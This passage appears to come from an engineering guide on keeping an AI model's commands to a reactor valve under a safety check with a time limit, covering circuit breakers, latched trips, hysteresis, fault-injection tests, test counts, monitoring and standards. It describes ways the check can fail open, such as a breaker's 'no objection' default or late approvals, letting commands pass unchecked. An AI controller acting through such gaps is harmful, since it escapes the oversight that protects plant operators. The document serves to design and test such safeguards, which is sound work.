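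Vestal's paper covers the planning, and later work added the rule for overruns. *A Bailout Protocol for Mixed Criticality Systems*, by Bate, Burns and Davis, summarises that rule as the standard model, in which the computer permanently abandons all the less important tasks if an important task exceeds its expected time. Bate and colleagues consider this unacceptable in practice because cars and aircraft also need those tasks, so they look for the earliest safe moment to resume them.

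The end of an overrun is the wrong signal for resuming normal operation, as an example with four tasks shows. The third task is expected to need 4 units of time but takes 10, and finishes at time 22. The fourth then starts, needing 8 units, with a deadline at 32. If the computer returned to normal at 22, the first task would start at 24 and run for 8 units, and the fourth would miss its deadline. Skipping that run of the first task recovers the lost time, but it is still too early to return to normal, because the second task would start at 26 and also make the fourth late. The protocol therefore waits until the fourth task finishes at time 30.

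The classification also needs care. Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, complain that researchers use "criticality" for several related but different things. A scheduler might drop the reactor's log first because it has no influence on the valve, but the log would then be missing for the overruns that an engineer later has to explain.

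### Circuit breakers

If the check runs on a shared server, overruns can keep causing more overruns after the original problem has gone. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, produced this effect on a server running a language model. Requests arrived at 60 per cent of the server's capacity, except during a 107-second burst at 2.7 times capacity. Without retries, normal service returned eight or nine minutes after the burst. When clients gave up after two minutes and retried up to three times, no request made in the twelve minutes after the burst received its answer. The server could not recover because four attempts per request raise the load from 0.6 to 2.4 times capacity.

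Aborting the abandoned jobs raised the share of answered requests only to between 12 and 38 per cent. The retries joined the back of the queue and typically reached the processor less than half a second before they timed out, so the server worked mostly on jobs that it soon aborted. Limiting retries to a tenth of first attempts restored normal service, but many requests from the burst went unanswered. A reactor controller can drop every retry, because a new proposal arrives a second later.

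A circuit breaker is a small piece of software that counts failed calls to another program. It is normally "closed" and lets calls through. After too many failures, it "opens" and rejects every call immediately, which gives the overloaded program time to recover. Later it lets a few trial calls through and closes again if they succeed. If many controllers share a server, each should wait a slightly different time before sending trial calls, or the calls will arrive together and overload the server again.

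"Open" and "closed" are also easy to confuse here. An open breaker stops the calls, so the safety controller behind it must fail closed, blocking commands that have not been checked. Many software libraries let the programmer supply a substitute answer to use while the breaker is open. If that answer is "no objection", every command goes out unchecked until the breaker closes, much as packets do while a Cisco firewall suspends a slow rule.

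The reactor's breaker can be very sensitive. At one overrun in 100,000 checks, there are 315 a year. If they were independent, a second one would follow within the next nine cycles only

315 × 9 / 100,000 = 0.028 times a year,

or once in about 35 years. Two overruns in ten cycles therefore almost certainly share a cause, and the controller has good reason to stop relying on the check. The gate then keeps the valve on the simple formula, even if the next check passes.

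### Latched trips and manual reset

A software circuit breaker usually resets itself, whereas a household one stays off until someone switches it back on. Engineers call the second kind of shutdown a latched trip. Latching is better when nobody knows the cause or when the fallback barely worked, because an automatic return to normal operation could repeat the event with less margin. It would be excessive for a brief overload, because someone would have to reset the system each time and would soon learn to do so without checking it.

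The latch has to survive a restart. If the controller keeps it only in working memory, switching the power off and on clears it, and so would a crash, even with nobody present. The reset should also require the button to be pressed and released, so that a jammed button can't cancel each new trip as it occurs. The reset should permit the return to normal operation without moving the valve itself, so that the controller still checks whether the conditions are right. The log records who pressed the button and when.

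If the investigation leads to a change in the check, the new version also needs a procedure for going into service. Malomgré and Simoens treat each correction to a safety check as a signed, numbered release that operators introduce in stages and can withdraw if it causes new faults. For the reactor, the new version could run alongside the old one for some days, on separate processors, before its approvals take effect.

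### Restoring the model's authority

While the formula controls the valve, the model can keep making proposals and the controller can keep checking them, without releasing any. This shows whether the check has recovered. On an overloaded server, a trial every ten seconds is safer than one every second. With the check on its own processor, the reactor's rule might be:

```
every second:
    if the model is in control
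       and 2 of the last 10 checks overran:
        give control to the formula
        trips = trips + 1
        good = 0

    if the formula is in control:
        if the check passed within 0.3 s
           and the temperature reading is valid
           and the temperature is between 83 and 87 °C:
            good = good + 1
        else:
            good = 0
        if trips < 3 and good ≥ 60 × trips:
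            return control to the model
```

The first return takes at least one minute and the second at least two. The third trip latches the controller, and only an operator can reset `trips` to zero. The controller should also reset the count after a period without a trip, such as a week, because otherwise three unrelated trips in a year would latch it.

After 60 good checks, the true overrun rate could still be as high as 5 per cent, by the rule of 3 / n. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 good checks, or 50 minutes. A one-minute wait is acceptable for an automatic return only because the breaker will trip again if the problem persists, and the fallback can handle another trip.

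The fallback can also remove the conditions that caused an overrun. Suppose the simulations are slow whenever the temperature changes fast. Once the formula steadies the vessel, the simulations speed up and the model regains control. The temperature then starts to move, the check overruns, and the formula takes over again. This cycle can repeat however many good checks the controller requires, which is why the rule counts trips. Before resetting the latch, an engineer should use the saved inputs to rerun the checks that overran. If they are still too slow, the overruns can recur.

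The model also needs the valve's actual position as an input. At 86 °C the formula holds the valve at 52 per cent. If the model works from its last proposal of 35 per cent as though it had been applied, it may now propose 34, and the step-size rule will reject the 18-point change. The controller would then never count a good check, so the model would never regain control. The remedy is to feed the measured valve position back to the model throughout, and to clear any corrections the model has built up while it had no influence on the plant.

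### Avoiding rapid switching

The rule above uses two thresholds, so an overrun counts at 0.5 seconds but a good check has to finish within 0.3 seconds. Engineers call this gap hysteresis. With a single threshold, checks that take about half a second would alternately pass and overrun, and control would switch back and forth. The valve needs up to three seconds for a full movement, so it might never reach either position. The monitor of the balancing pendulum that Nesti and colleagues built has a similar gap between its switching thresholds.

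There is little direct evidence on how much hysteresis helps during overloads. *Detecting and Mitigating Network Packet Overloads on Real-Time Devices in IoT Systems* (2021) tested four ways to protect a small controller from bursts of network traffic, including one with hysteresis and one without. All four had some effect, so an overload can ease without hysteresis.

A minimum stay in each mode guards against a different danger, instability caused by the switching itself. Maggio and colleagues note that a system can be stable in each of two modes and still become unstable when it switches between them, because each switch may add to a swing that the last one started. The model and the formula could each hold the reactor's temperature steady alone, yet make it oscillate when control alternates between them. In the simplified reactor, a deviation that halves every second falls below a thousandth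 of its original size in ten seconds, so after a one-minute stay there is almost nothing left for the next switch to amplify.

The minimum stay must apply only to returning control to the model. If the check fails two seconds after a return, the gate must start the fallback at once. The controller can limit the harm from such a failure by restoring the model's authority in steps, for example by keeping its commands within five percentage points of the formula's output for the first ten minutes.

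## Testing the time limit and the fallback

At 315 overruns a year, the reactor's fallback starts less than once a day, and the valve's spring or the latch may go unused for years. To find out whether they work, an engineer has to cause overruns on purpose, which is called fault injection. The tests can begin with the real controller connected to a simulated reactor. They should finish at the plant, with water in the vessel instead of chemicals, because engineers can only measure how long the valve takes to open against the coolant pressure once it is installed.

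### Five faults to inject

The tests start with a fault that leaves most of the system working and end with one that cuts off the controller:

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed check | Add a pause of 0.6, 5 or 60 seconds to the pressure simulation | The controller records "not checked" at 0.5 seconds and the gate starts the fallback |
| Stopped check | Kill the checking task, then repeat with the task frozen while it holds a lock on shared memory | The same, and the control loop keeps reading its inputs |
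| Late result | Hold back an approval until the next proposal has arrived | The controller logs the approval but does not use it |
| Overloaded processor | Run a busy task with a higher priority than the controller | The watchdog trips and the approval at the gate expires |
| Cut network | Unplug the cable to the gate, then replay old messages | The gate rejects the messages and the approval expires |

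A design that passes mild fault tests can still fail under more severe faults. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) compares three designs based on the Simplex architecture and reports tests on a small laboratory helicopter. All three designs cope when the complex controller sends nothing, sends the maximum voltage or runs late. The design that runs the complex and simple controllers as separate programs on one computer fails when a task uses too much processor time or locks a shared resource, when the operating system freezes, or when the computer reboots. The design with a second computer for the simple controller handles all four faults, as does the design with a watchdog, provided the watchdog restarts the whole computer quickly enough.

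If the check runs as an outside service, the tester also has to simulate an outage. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends triggering a timeout or a server error mid-conversation, then confirming that the application stops safely, logs the failure and sends nothing unchecked. It also recommends looking for background tasks that can call the model without going through the check. For a shared server, a load test like Project Iris's can show how many checks go missing when many users are active.

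### Measuring from the fault to the valve

The tester measures the time from the injected fault to the valve's first movement, and then to its fallback position. This requires a clock outside the controller, because a slow controller clock would distort the controller's log as well as the time limit. In the helicopter study, the simple controller switched on an output pin as soon as it ran, so the researchers could time the restart from outside. After several runs, they chose 250 milliseconds as a cautious upper bound. For the reactor, a separate recorder can capture the moment of the fault and the position of the valve stem. The stem position is needed because the valve's command signal looked correct at the batch reactor even though the linkage was broken.

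The last approval has 1.5 seconds to expire and the valve has 3 seconds to move, so the valve must be in position within 4.5 seconds of the fault. The engineer can test the sensor separately with a sudden change in temperature.

The measured delay depends on when the fault occurs. If the tester kills the checking task just before it answers, 0.2 seconds into its cycle, the previous approval has 0.3 seconds left. If the tester kills it just after it answers, the new approval has 1.3 seconds left. Injecting the fault at random times avoids a problem with always injecting it at the same point, which is that the test program could measure 0.3 seconds every time and miss the longer delay.

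The reactor's temperature also affects whether the test can detect the fallback. At 85 °C, the formula holds the valve at 40 per cent, which is also the last approved position, so a working fallback would not move the valve. The tester should start from the most closed position the rules allow and give the gate a simulated reading of 90 °C, at which the formula opens the valve fully.

Even if the valve opens in time, the wrong mechanism may have opened it. *Safety-related application software for machinery* (Huelke, Becker and Eggeling, 2024), a guide from the German accident insurers, warns that it can be hard to tell whether the diagnostic function under test or the controller's built-in software caused the safe state. For example, if the tester kills the checking task and the spring opens the valve, the gate may have lost power without the formula ever running. The recorder should therefore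 also capture which mechanism acted. The tester can then disable the mechanisms one at a time to see whether the next one takes over.

### Late answers, repeated overruns and restarts

An approval that arrives ten milliseconds after the limit is hard to handle because the controller has already recorded "not checked", but the approval would remain valid at the gate for almost another second. If one part of the program starts the fallback while another still forwards the approval, the valve begins to open and then turns back. Huelke and colleagues recommend testing time monitors with delays close to the limit, which for the reactor could be 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 seconds. In every run, the controller must either use the approval or start the fallback, never both.

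Random delays are a poor way to find such an error. If the error occurs only when the answer arrives within a particular 10-microsecond period, and the tester spreads the delays evenly over 100 milliseconds, each run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of triggering it. A series of 3,000 runs would then have only about a 26 per cent chance of finding it. A more effective test is to pause the program after it compares the time with the limit but before it acts on the result, and to deliver the answer during the pause.

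A second overrun can interfere with the response to the first. For example, a fallback might hold the valve for half a second after each overrun before opening it. One overrun causes a short delay, but if every check overruns, the valve moves for only half of each second and takes six seconds to open instead of three. The tester should therefore make at least ten checks in a row overrun. In another run, the tester should freeze the temperature reading while the formula is in control and check that the gate opens the valve fully.

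After a restart, the gate may treat an old approval as valid. Suppose it stores an expiry time of 5,000 seconds after start-up in memory that survives a power cut. Its clock restarts at zero, so an approval that had one second left appears valid for another 83 minutes. The gate must discard every stored approval when it starts. It also should not reuse the numbers it sends to the controller, because an old approval waiting in a network buffer could match one of them. The tester should try power cuts of a minute and of a tenth of a second, because the shorter cut may not clear ordinary memory.

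The restart time also matters. In the helicopter study, the simple controller chose only commands that would keep the helicopter recoverable both 50 milliseconds later, at the next cycle, and 300 milliseconds later, in case the computer restarted in between. If a spring opens the reactor's valve as soon as the gate loses power, a slow restart does no harm. But if the gate's output stays energised while its processor restarts, the valve stays where it is and the restart uses up part of the time budget.

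### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the fallback fails with probability p each time it is needed. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the engineer needs enough tests to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
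|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

At 20 seconds per test, 3,000 tests take about 17 hours and 30,000 take a week. Waiting for 3,000 real overruns would take nine and a half years.

The engineer has to set the number of tests and the rule for failures before testing begins. If the fallback fails in test 2,000 and a programmer corrects the error, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier tests were of a different program. The report should list every excluded run with the reason, because the engineer may be tempted to blame a failure on the test equipment and leave it out.

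The calculation assumes that the tests represent real overruns. Three thousand identical delays in the same reactor state are little better than one test, because a program given the same inputs and timing will usually do the same thing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends grouping generated test cases by cause, so that many variants of one fault are not mistaken for broad coverage. Its examples of faults to inject include false timestamps, low power and processors that slow down when hot, all of which could delay the reactor's check.

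Suppose 2,900 of the reactor's 3,000 tests delay the check and 100 cut the network. Even if the fallback works in all 100, its failure rate after a network cut could still be 3 per cent. If one real overrun in ten comes from a network fault, network faults alone could make the fallback fail in 3 of every 1,000 overruns, three times the claimed rate. The engineer should therefore either match the mix of tests to the causes recorded in service or make a separate claim for each cause.

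### What to record in service

The controller should log each proposal's identifier and result, each rule's start and finish times, and the time at which the gate accepted the command. At 200 bytes per proposal, a year's log takes up about 6 gigabytes, so there is no need to save only the failures. The most useful figures to monitor are these:

| Figure | When to act | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked commands released | At the first one | Take control from the model until an engineer finds the cause |
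| Slowest check of the day | Above 0.45 seconds | Find the cause within a week |
| Overruns per rule | At twice the rule's usual monthly number | Rerun the saved inputs and correct the rule |
| Valve's opening time in the fallback | Above 3 seconds | Stop using the model until the valve is repaired |

To find unchecked commands, an engineer should match identifiers as well as compare totals. The totals still agree if one command goes out unchecked and an approved one gets lost in the network.

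Tracking the slowest check each day gives an earlier warning than tracking the average. Suppose that over three months the average rises from 0.20 to 0.21 seconds, while the slowest check of the day rises from 0.38 to 0.46. At this pace the slowest check will reach the limit in about six weeks, even though the average has barely changed.

Counting overruns per rule can be misleading if the rules run one after another. A check may reach its time limit during the pressure simulation because the temperature simulation before it took 0.4 seconds. If the log included only the unfinished rule, an engineer would work on the wrong one.

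The 2026 survey recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. It also cautions that a record without harm may be due to limited use or luck. In the reactor, a year without an accident is little evidence that the fallback works if coolant pressure never dropped during an overrun.

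### Testing the limit after every software change

When Cloudflare's engineer accidentally removed the limit on processor time, the firewall's tests still passed. Ordinary tests cannot detect a missing time limit, because every check in them finishes and the limit never comes into play. The reactor's controller needs a test with a check that never finishes:

```
test "the time limit works":
    replace the pressure rule with an endless loop
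    propose 35 per cent
    require the result "not checked" within 0.55 s
    require the fallback to start within 1.5 s
    require that the gate never accepts 35 per cent
```

This is a regression test, which engineers repeat after each change to check that what used to work still does. It allows 0.05 seconds for recording the result. It should run with the settings that will be used in the plant, since a test version may have its own time limit. In a second test, engineers should rerun the slowest known inputs and reject the new version if any check takes longer than 0.44 seconds.

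Changes outside the rules can also affect the time limit. A new operating system may change task priorities, and a new communication library may have a different default timeout. Huelke and colleagues add that a fault can stay hidden through years of operation and take effect only after a modification. They advise restarting the development process at the phase where the change was made. After a code change, this may mean repeating code review, integration testing and validation.

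Repeating all 3,000 tests after every small correction would be impractical. If a change affects only the temperature rule and the gate runs separate code, the engineer can reasonably keep the old results for the gate and repeat a smaller set of tests on the whole chain. Any change to the gate, the time limit or the fallback should require the full series again, which is another reason to keep the gate small and change it rarely.

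Someone other than the programmer should evaluate the results. How independent that person must be depends on the program and its performance level, which runs from a to e, with e for the highest risks. For ordinary safety programs on machines, Huelke and colleagues consider another person on the same project sufficient at levels c and d, but call for someone outside the activity under review at level e. For complex programs or new technology, they recommend an independent person at level d and an independent department at level e. These stricter recommendations would probably apply to a reactor simulation or an AI checker.

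### What standards and law require

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part covers validation and the duties of organisations that modify safety software (IEC, 2010). The forthcoming third edition adds requirements on regression testing (IEC, 2026), but much less on AI. The summary of its general part mentions a clarification of the scope, but limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers to outside guidance (IEC, 2026).

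ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report with guidance from January 2024, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The illustrative reactor is in the second category because fixed rules check the model's commands. If a language model checked them instead, AI would be inside the safety function, though the timer and the fallback could remain conventional. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The part containing the examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026.

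*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains how the standards for road vehicles fit together. ISO 26262 prescribes methods such as fault injection for software, depending on the level of risk, but sets no target failure rates for it. ISO/PAS 8800 adds tests of how a model copes with disturbances and with inputs unlike its training data. Updates to a model or its configuration must trigger a new assessment of the safety assumptions. For a safety controller, this assessment must include the time limit, because a larger checking model may be more accurate but slower.

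In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until dedicated standards exist, high-risk AI systems that meet the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act are presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements too.

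Under the recitals of the 2026 regulation, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if the provider intends it solely to optimise performance, for example by making a robot more efficient. A model that checks a robot's commands for danger therefore fulfils a safety function, and a manufacturer who replaces fixed rules with such a model may take on additional legal duties.

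The official summaries of these standards contain no time limit for AI checkers, no method for bounding their response times and no required number of overrun tests. The 2026 regulation leaves the detailed requirements for machinery to later acts. An assessor therefore has to work from the general principle that a safety function must act within the time the process allows, whatever technology performs the check.

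### Questions for an assessor

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Can a command reach the valve without a finished check? | A diagram of every path to the valve, with a test result for each |
| Why is the time limit 0.5 seconds? | A time budget with measured sensor and valve times and a stated starting point |
| Does the valve reach a safe position after each of the five faults? | Recordings from an independent instrument, including late answers, repeated overruns and restarts |
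| What supports the claimed failure rate? | The number of tests for each cause, with all failures and excluded runs |
| Which faults could disable both the check and the fallback? | A list of shared parts and a test that disables each one |
| Does the time limit still work in the installed version? | A regression test with an endless check, run on that version and its settings |
| Would anyone notice that the checks are getting slower? | A year of daily slowest times, with the alarms raised and the action taken |
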